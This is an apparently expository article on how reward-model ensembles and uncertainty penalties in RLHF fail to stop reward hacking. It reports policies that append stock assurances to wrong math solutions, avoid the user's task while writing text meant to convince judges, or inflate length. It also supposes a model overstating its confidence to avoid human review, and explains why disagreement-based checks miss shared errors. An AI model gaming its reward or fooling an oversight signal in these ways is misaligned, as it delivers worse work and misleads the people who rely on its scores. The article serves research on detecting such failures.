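# Can optimizing policies and situationally aware models get past uncertainty penalties?

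## What is an uncertainty penalty, and what does it mean to exploit one?

An uncertainty penalty is a deduction from the reward that an AI model's output earns. The more uncertain the score, the larger the deduction. For example, when several scoring models give an answer different scores, the answer earns less than the average of those scores. Engineers apply these penalties mainly to language models tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, one model produces answers, a second model scores them for how much people would like them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The second model makes mistakes, and any process that searches hard enough for high scores will find some of them. The penalty should make those mistakes less rewarding. An output exploits the penalty if it is poor but still earns a high reward after the deduction.

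The *policy* is the model that produces the outputs, whether it is being trained or only sampled from during a search. The *reward model* scores those outputs. Its score is the *proxy reward*, a stand-in for the true quality that people care about but cannot check for every output.

### How a reward model learns from comparisons

People can usually compare two answers more easily than they can write an ideal one, so developers collect comparisons: a prompt, the answer a person chose and the answer that person rejected. The standard way to turn these into scores goes back to a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it in a few steps. Each answer has a hidden positive strength p, and the chance that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is p₁/(p₁ + p₂). Writing each strength as p = e^r,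 where r can be any number, and dividing through by the numerator gives the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the answers, and r is the reward model. Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimizing −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the dataset. If r scores the chosen answer one point higher than the rejected one, the formula gives that choice a probability of 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If r scores it one point lower, the probability is 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. In practice, engineers replace a pretrained language model's output layer with a small one that returns a single number. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) shows that training only this last layer is logistic regression on the difference between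 the two answers' features.

The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a given prompt leaves the fit to the data unchanged, so a reward model's scores have no natural zero. This is harmless with one reward model but causes trouble with several, as explained below.

### From score to optimization

The simplest way to use a reward model is *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. This leaves the policy's weights unchanged but shifts the distribution of answers that reach the user. Researchers measure the shift by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the logarithm of the factor by which each output has become more likely, averaged over the new distribution. For best-of-n the usual formula is log n − (n − 1)/n, which *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal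 and colleagues, 2023) treats as an upper bound. The formula gives about 1.8 nats (units of the natural logarithm) for 16 samples and about 8.4 for 12,500.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, in many small updates that each make well-rewarded answers more probable. To stop it from wandering too far, developers usually subtract a KL penalty. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, write the resulting reward for an answer a to a question q as

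R(q, a) − β log[π(a|q) / π_init(a|q)]

where π is the current policy, π_init the policy at the start and β the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become ten times likelier than it was at the start therefore costs 2.3β. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used a penalty of this type in 2026.

A KL penalty grows as the policy moves away from its starting point, whether or not the reward model's score is right. A real improvement and a fluke of the reward model therefore get the same penalty if they are equally far from the starting policy. Eisenstein and colleagues make this point and add that developers want the policy to move away from its starting point wherever they can be confident of a gain. An uncertainty penalty is meant to indicate where the score deserves confidence.

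That indication is needed because the reward model's inputs change. The model is typically trained on comparisons of answers sampled from the starting policy, as in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), and its measured accuracy holds for answers of that type. Optimization then selects for extreme scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) distinguishes several things that can go wrong at this point, two of which matter here.

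One problem is that optimization selects for noise as well as quality. Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Then the expected gain in true quality is the gain in proxy reward multiplied by Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(noise)). With equal variances, an answer that scores four points above average is on average only two points above average in true quality. Quality still rises with the score, but more slowly.

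The other effect is worse. Suppose longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, so the reward model learned to favour length. Optimization then pushes the policy towards answers longer than any in those comparisons, where extra length no longer helps, and the link between score and quality weakens or reverses. Gao and colleagues expect this effect to explain most of the declines in true quality that they measured. *Overoptimization* is when the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. It differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples and badly on new ones. An overoptimized policy may earn high proxy rewards even on prompts it wasn't trained on, but those rewards no longer track true quality.

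### Ensembles and what their disagreement measures

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models that score the same output. Coste and colleagues train five on identical data with different random seeds, which vary the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the training examples. Ideally, the models will agree where the data determine the score and extrapolate differently where the data do not. *Disagreement*, the spread of the models' scores for one output, would then show where the ensemble is extrapolating.

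The spread should capture *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from limited data or knowledge and which more data could reduce. Preference data also contain noise that more data can't remove. Human annotators typically agree with one another only 60 to 75% of the time, according to figures that Coste and colleagues cite. If people split evenly between two equally good answers, then with unlimited data every member of the ensemble would score the two alike and the spread would vanish, but the next annotator's choice would still be unpredictable. There is no reason to penalize that unpredictability, since either answer would do.

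*Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), a study of learned models of robot dynamics, follows earlier work in distinguishing these two sources of error from *model inadequacy*, where the form of the model cannot represent the truth. The spread across ensemble members estimates at most the uncertainty about the model's parameters, so members that share the same inadequacy can agree perfectly on a wrong prediction.

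There are several ways to turn k member scores R₁, …, R_k into one reward:

- The mean, (1/k) Σ Rᵢ, dilutes a single member's error without removing it. If one member overrates an output badly enough, the policy can still profit.
- The minimum, minᵢ Rᵢ, holds the reward down as long as at least one member does not overrate the output. It needs no tuning, but its caution can cost performance.
- The mean minus the standard deviation, which Eisenstein and colleagues test, charges directly for spread. Engineers can multiply the standard deviation by a coefficient to make the charge heavier or lighter.
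- The mean minus λ times the variance, which Coste and colleagues use with λ = 0.5 in their main best-of-n results, charges for the square of the spread.

Only the last two are uncertainty penalties in the strict sense, though the minimum behaves much like one. The choice between standard deviation and variance matters because squaring makes the penalty very small for small disagreements and very large for large ones. Doubling every score also doubles the standard deviation but quadruples the variance, so a λ that suited one ensemble may be far too harsh or too mild for another.

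Because reward scores have no fixed zero, one member can score every answer to a prompt three points higher than the others do. That member will then almost never supply the minimum, and the spread will be large for a reason unrelated to uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore add a term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each comparison towards a sum of zero. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) maps all scores to a common scale before computing disagreement, which it defines as the variance of the members' scores.

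Ensembles also take extra memory and computation because every output needs several scores, so *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) looks for estimates that need less of both. Ensembles are still used, for example in *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that arranges products, videos and advertisements for online shoppers. Its engineers subtract 0.01 standard deviations from the ensemble's mean predictions of clicks, orders and sales value. They describe the result as a conservative heuristic with no statistical guarantee and note that it does not correct bias shared by all members.

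### A worked example with four reward models

Four reward models score three candidate outputs, and each output's penalized score is the mean of its four scores minus their standard deviation. Output A is good (true quality 1), while B and C are worthless (true quality 0).

| Output | True quality | Four scores | Mean | Minimum | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
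| A | 1 | 1.0, 1.2, 0.8, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| B | 0 | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 1.25 | 0 | 2.17 | −0.92 |
| C | 0 | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 0.07 | 1.93 |

For B the mean is 1.25. One score lies 3.75 above it and three lie 1.25 below, so the variance is 4.69 and the standard deviation is 2.17. Ranking A and B by mean score alone selects B, the worthless output, because one reward model has made a huge error. The penalty reverses the choice, as uncertainty penalties are meant to do in such cases.

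When C is added, it wins by more than a point. All four reward models overrate it by about the same amount, so their scores are close together and the penalty is tiny. Taking the minimum of the four scores also selects C. A heavier penalty slightly increases C's lead over A, because C's scores have half the standard deviation of A's. If κ is the coefficient on the standard deviation, the lead is 1 + 0.07κ. The choice of κ does matter for B, which loses to A only if κ exceeds about 0.12.

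C's weakness is a *shared error*, a mistake that all members of the ensemble make in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues give real examples of both types of output, using reward models trained on human judgements of an assistant's helpfulness. One is an off-topic reply that a single reward model scored as good but the ensemble marked down. The other is a wordy reply that does not answer the user, which every member rated favourably. The arithmetic shows only that such outputs can win despite the penalty, and experiments are needed to measure how often they do in real training.

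### Blind and knowing exploitation

The policy in this example doesn't need to know that four reward models exist. Suppose one in a thousand of a policy's answers resembles C, and that any such answer beats all the honest ones. With best-of-16, the chance that at least one turns up is about 1.6%. With a thousand samples it is 63%, and with four thousand it is 98%. The policy is the same throughout, and only the amount of search has grown. Afrin and Shihab analyse this procedure, in which a generator draws a number of candidates and the one with the best ensemble score is selected. Selection alone is enough to favour the ensemble's errors. Reinforcement learning can favour them too, because each update makes high-scoring answers more probable, and a C-like habit can spread through the policy's answers over thousands of updates. The penalty affects which errors remain, because it filters out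 errors like B but not errors like C.

This is *blind exploitation*, and it needs no intention or awareness. Even a random generator could do it with a large enough sample.

*Knowing exploitation* occurs when a policy actively manipulates the proxy. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, whose taxonomy Gao and colleagues adopt, call this the adversarial form of Goodhart's law (the adage that a measure ceases to be a good one once it becomes a target). Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, but considered it entirely plausible that later systems could. They warned that the regularities they had measured might then break down.

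To knowingly exploit an uncertainty penalty, a model would need *situational awareness*, meaning that it knows what it is and whether it is being trained, tested or used. It would also need to know that someone measures its uncertainty, be able to change that measurement, and have some reason to do so. In such cases, the uncertainty in question is often the model's own. An overseer may estimate it from the confidence the model states, the probabilities it assigns to its words, the agreement between its repeated answers, or its internal activations. Any such quantity is an *uncertainty signal*.

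Suppose an overseer sends a task to a human whenever a model's stated confidence falls below 70%. The model has a 50% chance of being right but states 90%. It may have overstated its confidence to keep the task. Or it may have learned a confident manner in training because raters liked confident answers, in which case it would state 90% whether or not anyone used the number. The transcript looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart, an experimenter has to vary what the model believes about how its answer will be used and see whether its stated confidence changes.

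## Do policies still exploit reward models that are combined or penalized for uncertainty?

Policies still exploit reward models that are combined or penalized for uncertainty, although combining them usually makes the problem milder. In the experiments that show this, researchers train or search against an ensemble of reward models, then assess the outputs with a separate measure of quality that the policy did not optimize. The choice of that measure matters a great deal, because a weak one can miss the same errors as the ensemble.

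### The gold reward model test

Collecting enough human ratings to track quality through a whole training run is too expensive for most researchers, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy reward models on most of those labels. They then optimized a policy against one proxy at a time and recorded the gold score, which rose at first and later fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

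For best-of-n sampling, a short formula fits the gold score:

gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL

KL is the divergence from the starting policy, d is its square root, α reflects the early gains, and β reflects the damage from exploited errors. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at d = α/β, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, then tested it on searches of up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data each improved gold scores, though *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the 2022 experiments produced no explicit law for dataset size.

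The test defines true quality as the gold model's score, so it can't detect when the gold model overrates an output.

### A near-complete fix with synthetic labels

Coste and colleagues used this test to see whether an ensemble could prevent the fall in quality. They rebuilt it with openly available models: a gold model with 7 billion parameters, a policy with 1.4 billion, and ensembles of five proxies, which had 44 million parameters each in most experiments. They trained the proxies either on the gold model's unaltered labels or with 25% of the labels flipped to imitate disagreement among human annotators. They then compared single proxies with three of the combined scores described above: the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty.

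The best-of-n experiments used up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to any overoptimization, with clean or noisy labels. The plain mean did lead to overoptimization with noisy labels. The ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single proxy's with clean labels and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones.

Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The researchers trained policies for 3,000 steps with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for RLHF at the time. Without a KL penalty, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Adding a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did stop it, without notably reducing performance. A KL penalty alone needed a coefficient of 0.2 to do the same, and the policy then performed much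 worse. The paper's claim that conservative objectives "practically eliminate" overoptimization therefore applies to best-of-n, while in reinforcement learning they also needed a small KL penalty.

The spread of the ensemble's scores suggests why the variance penalty helped. With noisy labels, the variance among the five scores grew about 2.5-fold when the policy trained against the mean alone, but only by about 20% when training also penalized variance, with λ = 0.1. Training against the mean had evidently pushed the policy towards outputs that one faulty scorer overrates, like B in the worked example above, and the penalty removed the benefit of producing them.

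The benefit didn't require careful tuning of λ, since most reasonable values worked. Ensembles of four did about as well as ensembles of five, and the gains persisted with reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, nearly the size of the policy. Coste and colleagues left open whether the results would hold for other datasets, for larger models, or when developers keep retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback.

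### Human labels and different pretraining runs

Eisenstein and colleagues gave reward model ensembles a tougher test, using human preference data. They suspected that ensembles might fail because their members share a pretrained model, which Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving had blamed for the negative results they reported with such ensembles in 2022. If so, members that differed only in the random seed of the final training stage would make largely the same errors.

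To test this, the researchers pretrained five versions of the T5 language model from scratch at each of three sizes (220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters). The versions differed only in their random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. The researchers then fine-tuned each version five times for each task, producing 25 reward models per task and size. They could group these into *pretrain ensembles*, whose five members come from different pretraining runs, and *fine-tune ensembles*, whose members come from the same pretraining run.

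There were three tasks:

- TL;DR, in which the policy summarizes posts from the discussion site Reddit.
- Helpfulness, in which it writes the next reply of a digital assistant.
- XSum/NLI, in which it writes summaries that should be factually consistent with a source document. The reward models here learned from labelled examples of whether one text follows from another, not from preferences.

The 25 reward models performed similarly on ordinary test data. At the largest size, their accuracy on TL;DR averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. They differed more under optimization. When two reward models from different pretraining runs were each used to pick the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on TL;DR and Helpfulness. The answers a reward model scored highest also scored well with models from the same pretraining run, but considerably worse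 with models from other runs. Members of a fine-tune ensemble therefore overrate many of the same answers, and their disagreement understates how uncertain a score is.

The win rates followed the same order. On TL;DR, with the largest reward models and the mean as the combined score, an evaluator preferred the best-of-n output to the starting policy's output 90% of the time for the pretrain ensemble, 87.3% for the fine-tune ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. The method of combining scores made little difference. The mean was usually the best or close to it, subtracting the standard deviation did slightly better with the smaller reward models on TL;DR, and the minimum did worse overall. In these experiments, most of the benefit came from having ensemble members that differed from one another, and penalizing their disagreement added little.

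In reinforcement learning the policy moved much further from its starting point, and quality sometimes declined. In some runs, scores from the main evaluator, a larger reward model called T5-XXL, fell even as the training objective improved. This happened most with single reward models and in many cases with fine-tune ensembles. With pretrain ensembles it happened only when the reward models were the smallest size. But T5-XXL was trained on the same data as those reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. As a second evaluator, the researchers prompted PaLM-2, a general language model that had not been trained on the preference data, to pick the better of two outputs. PaLM-2's judgments showed more decline than T5-XXL's scores did.

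### Five habits that every reward model favoured

Average scores can hide what a policy has learned to do. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore compared outputs from before and after training and identified five changes that stood out. They then counted how often each one occurred as training went on:

| Task | Change during reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness | The share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, against about 8% in the preference data |
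| TL;DR | Summaries became twice as long |
| TL;DR | The longest sequence of characters that a summary shared with its post doubled, a sign of more copying |
| XSum/NLI | Summaries became shorter |
| XSum/NLI | Fewer summaries contained numbers |

Human annotators showed no preference for lists, which made up about 8% of both the replies they preferred and the ones they rejected. They did slightly prefer longer summaries, but the trained policy's summaries were far longer than typical examples in the data. For factual consistency, a short summary without figures is a safe choice because it makes few claims that could be wrong, but it is also less informative.

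The counts for the ensemble come from policies trained against the mean of a pretrain ensemble, without a penalty for disagreement. There is only indirect evidence that a penalty would not have helped. Policies trained against the individual members drifted in the same direction, so the members must have rewarded the same habits. This evidence is strong for length, which changed greatly with both the ensemble and its members. It is weaker for lists, because the share reached about half in policies trained against only three of the five members, so a penalty might have slowed that drift somewhat.

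The members' average disagreement rose during the same kind of training, especially under a weak KL penalty. Every 2,000 steps on TL;DR, the researchers sampled five summaries of each post and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Disagreement on this measure could grow even though the members agreed on the bad habits, because it only compares summaries of the same post. If all five are too long, length no longer separates them, and the ranking depends on finer points that the reward models disagree on. An engineer who monitored this average would see disagreement grow without learning that the summaries had become too long.

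### Why the two studies reach different verdicts

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of preference labels | A gold reward model, with or without 25% of labels flipped | Human annotators |
| Difference between members | Fine-tuning seed | Pretraining seed or fine-tuning seed |
| Largest best-of-n search | 12,500 answers | 64 answers |
| Length of reinforcement learning | 3,000 steps | Roughly to convergence, at several strengths of KL penalty |
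| Measure of true quality | The gold model that supplied the labels | A larger reward model, a prompted language model and counts of particular habits |

The labels probably account for much of the difference, because an ensemble has a much better chance against random errors than systematic ones. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random adds errors that favour no particular style of answer. Five reward models will fit this noise somewhat differently, so their disagreement shows where they have fit it. People's mistakes are more systematic: if annotators tend to prefer longer summaries, every model in the ensemble can learn to favour length.

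Training time also matters. Coste and colleagues recorded KL divergence and reward as a run progressed. Eisenstein and colleagues object that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have found the highest reward available at that distance from its starting point, and so may not have found the worst errors either. They therefore trained a separate policy for each strength of KL penalty until its reward had more or less settled. Distance alone can't explain the disagreement, because Coste and colleagues searched further in best-of-n.

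The synthetic test was also less likely to reveal a problem. Its gold model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so a habit that the gold model scored highly could not count against the policy. Eisenstein and colleagues found the lists and the copying by reading outputs. Their results are the better guide to ordinary RLHF, where the labels come from people, but the synthetic test still shows that a penalty works well when the ensemble members' errors differ.

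### Cheaper penalties

Both teams kept several full reward models in memory, and others tried to use less memory. Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, built an ensemble from low-rank adapters, which are small trainable additions to a shared model. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the members of such an ensemble differ only in their fine-tuning. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* uses one reward model instead of an ensemble and optimizes the policy against the lowest reward in a range calculated around that model's score. In Eisenstein and colleagues' view, this method accounts for the uncertainty from a limited number of comparisons but not the uncertainty from pretraining.

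Ensembles remained the predominant method in early 2026, according to *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for reward models that estimate their own uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) proposes a more general basis for penalties. Its reward model outputs a probability distribution over rewards instead of a single number, and a formula turns that distribution into one effective reward. One way to obtain the formula is to imagine an adversary who can shift the distribution to make the expected reward as low as possible, but who pays a price τ for every nat of KL divergence from the original. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the result is

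effective reward = −τ log E[e^(−r/τ)] = μ − σ²/(2τ)

This is the variance penalty again, with λ = 1/(2τ). The λ of 0.5 that Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n corresponds to τ = 1. The derivation gives λ a meaning, but the protection is only as good as the estimates of μ and σ². If the reward model confidently overrates an output, σ² is close to zero and the adversary can hardly lower the reward.

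*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) argues that conservative training on a fixed dataset can make reward hacking worse once the policy starts learning from its own new outputs. The paper uses three reward models of 1.7 billion parameters to supply both the reward and the uncertainty estimate.

### Panels of language-model judges

In several experiments from 2026, researchers prompt general-purpose language models to grade answers. Models from different companies differ in architecture and training data, so a panel of them should be more diverse than five T5 models that differ by a random seed.

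Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tried such a panel on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems with known answers, so they could measure true accuracy exactly. Their reward is the logarithm of the probability that an evaluator answers "Yes" to "Is the answer correct?". When the policy evaluated its own answers, training on this reward raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model, from about 30% to over 90%. A comparison run that used the true answers as its reward did about as well.

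When they kept training far beyond that point, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward continued to rise. The policy had learned to add stock phrases to wrong solutions, assuring the reader that they were correct. They repeated the experiment with four evaluators: the policy itself and frozen copies of Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, because the policy again found stock phrases that most of the evaluators accepted.

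Rentschler and Roberts averaged the four evaluators' log-probabilities without subtracting a penalty for disagreement, but averaging logarithms already lowers the score when evaluators disagree. If three evaluators give a solution a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the ordinary average is about 75%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to about 31%. That is lower than if all four had given 50%. A single firm objection would therefore have lowered the reward sharply, and the continued rise in reward suggests that such objections had become rare. One weakness of the panel is that the policy was one of the four evaluators, so that evaluator changed along with the outputs it was scoring. In the single-evaluator setting, giving the evaluator the true answer on just 1% of the prompts largely prevented the collapse.

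*Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent evidence in favour of using disagreement between judges. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer medical and scientific questions, using judges that score each answer against a written list of criteria. The policy writes eight answers to each prompt, and an update makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers measure disagreement as the gap between two judges' ratings divided by the largest possible gap. If it exceeds a threshold, they replace the answer's reward with the average reward of the remaining answers in its group, so that the answer has no effect on the update. An uncertainty penalty would instead push the policy away from such answers.

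On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the policy trained with DeepSeek-V3.1 as its only judge scored 0.338, and the one trained with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite scored 0.296. Averaging the two judges' ratings gave 0.307, worse than using DeepSeek-V3.1 alone. The score rose to 0.347 when the researchers ignored the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges disagreed most. The best result, 0.364, came from a run that paired DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini and also gave more weight to whichever judge was more certain of its rating. The best single judge had reached 0.339.

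Other results in the same paper make the effect look fragile. With the second pair of judges, ignoring disputed answers without weighting by certainty scored 0.295, lower than either judge alone. In a comparison of thresholds on 1,000 prompts, only one of the four settings beat no filtering. The most lenient setting removed about 2% of the answers, yet the score fell from 0.314 to 0.273. Removing so few answers seems unlikely to cause such a large drop, and variation between training runs may partly explain it. On the science test GPQA Diamond, where the researchers trained each configuration with five seeds, the gain over the best single judge (0.412 against 0.406) was not statistically significant.

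The length problem from 2023 also returned. Before training, about 4% of the policy's answers reached a limit of 4,000 characters. After training, the share was 16% with Gemini as the judge, 43% with GPT-4o-mini, 76% with DeepSeek and 97% with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. The share rose with every judge, even though they come from different companies. An explicit length penalty cut it to 0.2% for GPT-4o-mini without lowering the score. Measuring disagreement between two judges would not have revealed the problem if both gave long answers higher scores. Liu, Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves shared biases in place and might discard an answer in which one judge has correctly detected a safety problem that the other missed.

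### When the judges wrongly reject good answers

The errors so far have all been overestimates, where several scorers reward something bad. Judges can also share an unjustified doubt, and Yue and Vance (2026) show how this affects a policy in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. In 814 training runs, they taught models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An answer earns 1 if the judge accepts it and 0 if the judge rejects it, while an admission of ignorance earns 0.5. Lenient judges accept many wrong answers, and policies trained with them never learn to admit ignorance, so the researchers set a high threshold for acceptance.

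The strict judges tended to reject even correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire or Yugoslavia. On the 750 training questions, the policy gave twelve correct answers of this type, and a majority vote of five judges rejected ten or eleven of them. On new questions, the two models trained on that vote refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known before. The models had not forgotten these capitals. When the researchers blocked the phrase "I don't know" in models trained with single strict judges, those models named at least 90% of the refused capitals correctly.

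Yue and Vance confirmed the cause by changing only the twelve verdicts by hand. One model refused 5% of new questions about former capitals when all twelve were accepted, and 90% when all twelve were rejected. Overall accuracy and refusal rate did not reveal the loss, because the policy answered other types of question more often.

Conservative ways of combining scores don't protect correct answers that most judges reject. A rule that accepts only unanimously approved answers will reject them too, provided that each judge keeps the same threshold for approval. An uncertainty penalty can only lower a reward, so it guards against overrated outputs but can't correct the scores of outputs that judges underrate because they share a doubt.

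The same experiments help explain which errors spread. When a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the policy memorized that answer for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new questions. A preference about the form of an answer spread readily. Rewarding long answers made answers to new questions longer in all eight runs that tested it. This fits the habits Eisenstein and colleagues found. A policy can make almost any answer longer or turn it into a list, so one shared preference can raise its reward on thousands of prompts. But Yue and Vance studied only short factual answers and kept their policies close to the starting point with a KL penalty. We don't yet know whether a doubt about a type of question spreads the same way in longer writing.

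### High scores from judges outside the training

A policy might also learn outputs that score well with judges it never trained against. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) observed this with single judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold standard, rating answers from 0 to 9, and trained smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its ratings. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold model's reasoning. The researchers then trained policies from three different starting models against these judges.

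When the judges scored immediately, all the policies trained with them ended up exploiting them. Most reached the maximum reward of 9, while the gold model's scores eventually fell, as in the 2022 experiments. Larger judges delayed the decline, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

The policies trained with reasoning judges got much higher gold scores, but at least one of them did so by exploiting the gold reward model. The scores improved slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then climbed steeply. When the researchers read 100 outputs from one of these policies, which had started from Llama-3.1-8B, they found the same strategy throughout. The policy avoided the user's task and added text designed to convince a judge that it had responded well. The gold model still failed to detect this strategy after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to counter it.

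The outputs also scored well with GPT-4.1, which had played no part in the training. On Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark on which GPT-4.1 compares pairs of answers, the policy beat the reference model about 90% of the time in the creative writing section but 39% of the time in the section of difficult prompts. A second policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared answers in pairs, scored 91% and 86% on the two sections by similar means. Policies trained from the other two starting models did not reach comparable results on the benchmark.

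The training judge, the gold model and GPT-4.1 all gave these outputs high marks, so a panel of the three would probably have disagreed little, and an uncertainty penalty would have lowered the reward only slightly. But the training judge and the gold model were closely related. When Liu, Yu and colleagues trained reasoning judges without the gold model's written reasoning, the resulting policies still earned top marks from their own judge but scored poorly with the gold model. A panel of one such judge and the gold model would have disagreed, and a penalty could have made the exploit less rewarding. The researchers did not train a policy against such a panel, so we don't know whether the policy would have given up the exploit or found a version that satisfied both judges.

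## Why does disagreement miss an error that every member shares?

Disagreement depends only on the differences between the members' scores, so an error that raises every score by the same amount doesn't change it. Afrin and Shihab use this observation to derive formulas for how much error survives averaging and how much of it a search can exploit. Other researchers have measured how much the errors of real judges overlap, and found that panels of nine to 32 language models are equivalent to only about two to four independent judges.

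### Splitting a score into its parts

Suppose J ensemble members score the same answer on a common scale. In the simplest version of the model, member j's score is

R_j = q + c + u_j

where q is the answer's true quality, c is an error that all members share, and u_j is member j's individual error. The errors vary from answer to answer, average zero over the answers the policy might give, and are independent of one another.

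The mean score is q + c + ū, where ū is the average of the individual errors. Subtracting it from member j's score leaves u_j − ū. Both the quality and the shared error have cancelled, so disagreement, which is the average square of these differences, depends on the individual errors alone:

- variance of the mean's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J
- expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1)/J

Adding members shrinks Var(u)/J towards zero but doesn't change Var(c). In the worked example, output C had a true quality of 0 and scores of 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 and 2.0, so its shared error is 2 and its individual errors are 0, 0.1, −0.1 and 0. Averaging the scores cancels the individual errors but leaves the shared error of 2.

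The same result can be written in terms of correlation, which researchers can estimate if they know the right answers. Let s² be the variance of each member's total error and r the average correlation between two members' errors. The variance of the mean error is the sum of J variances and J(J − 1) covariances, divided by J²:

Var(mean error) = [J s² + J(J − 1) r s²]/J² = s²(1/J + (J − 1)r/J)

An average of independent members would have an error variance of s² divided by their number. Equating the two gives the *effective number of members*:

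J_eff = J/(1 + (J − 1)r)

Survey statisticians have long used this formula to correct for respondents who resemble one another. If r is 0, J members count as J independent ones. If r is 0.5, four members count as 1.6 independent ones and a hundred count as 1.98. The limit is 1/r, however many members an engineer adds.

Expected disagreement in this notation is s²(1 − r)(J − 1)/J, so expected disagreement and the variance of the mean error always add up to s². Suppose two ensembles each have five equally accurate members, with s = 1. If r is 0.9 in the first, its disagreement averages 0.08 and its mean error has a variance of 0.92. If r is 0.1 in the second, its disagreement averages 0.72 and its mean error has a variance of 0.28. The second ensemble has nine times the disagreement but less than a third of the error variance, so an engineer who took low disagreement as a sign of reliability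 would choose the wrong ensemble.

An uncertainty penalty, however, compares outputs scored by one ensemble. If the individual errors are normally distributed with the same variance for every output, disagreement is unrelated even to ū, because the mean and spread of a normal sample are independent. Subtracting disagreement from the reward then only adds noise. The penalty helps when individual errors are larger on some outputs than on others, or when one member occasionally makes a huge error, as with output B.

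Afrin and Shihab's full model also gives each member an offset for each prompt, which can add to disagreement but does not change how the mean ranks the answers.

### Why the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error

Take any quantity h that varies between answers and averages zero. Add it to the quality and subtract it from the shared error:

(q + h) + (c − h) + u_j = q + c + u_j = R_j

Every score is the same as before, so every statistic computed from the scores is too. C's four scores are equally consistent with an excellent answer with no shared error and a worthless answer with a shared error of 2. No average, minimum, penalty or learned combination of the scores can tell these cases apart, and adding more members of the same kind would not help. Afrin and Shihab call this the identification limit.

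To get around a shared error, we need either evidence of quality from outside the ensemble or an assumption about the form of the error. The CARE method, for example, models judges' scores as a mixture of quality and common confounding factors. It recovers the quality if that model is right, but this can't be fully confirmed from the scores.

Researchers who lack exact answers often measure members' errors against the scores of a stronger judge. When that judge makes a random error, it enters every member's measured error with the same sign, so it looks exactly like a shared error. If the judge's error has variance τ², the apparent variance of the mean error rises by τ², while disagreement among members does not change. The measured overlap between judges' errors therefore depends partly on the quality of the reference labels.

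### How much a search can gain from error

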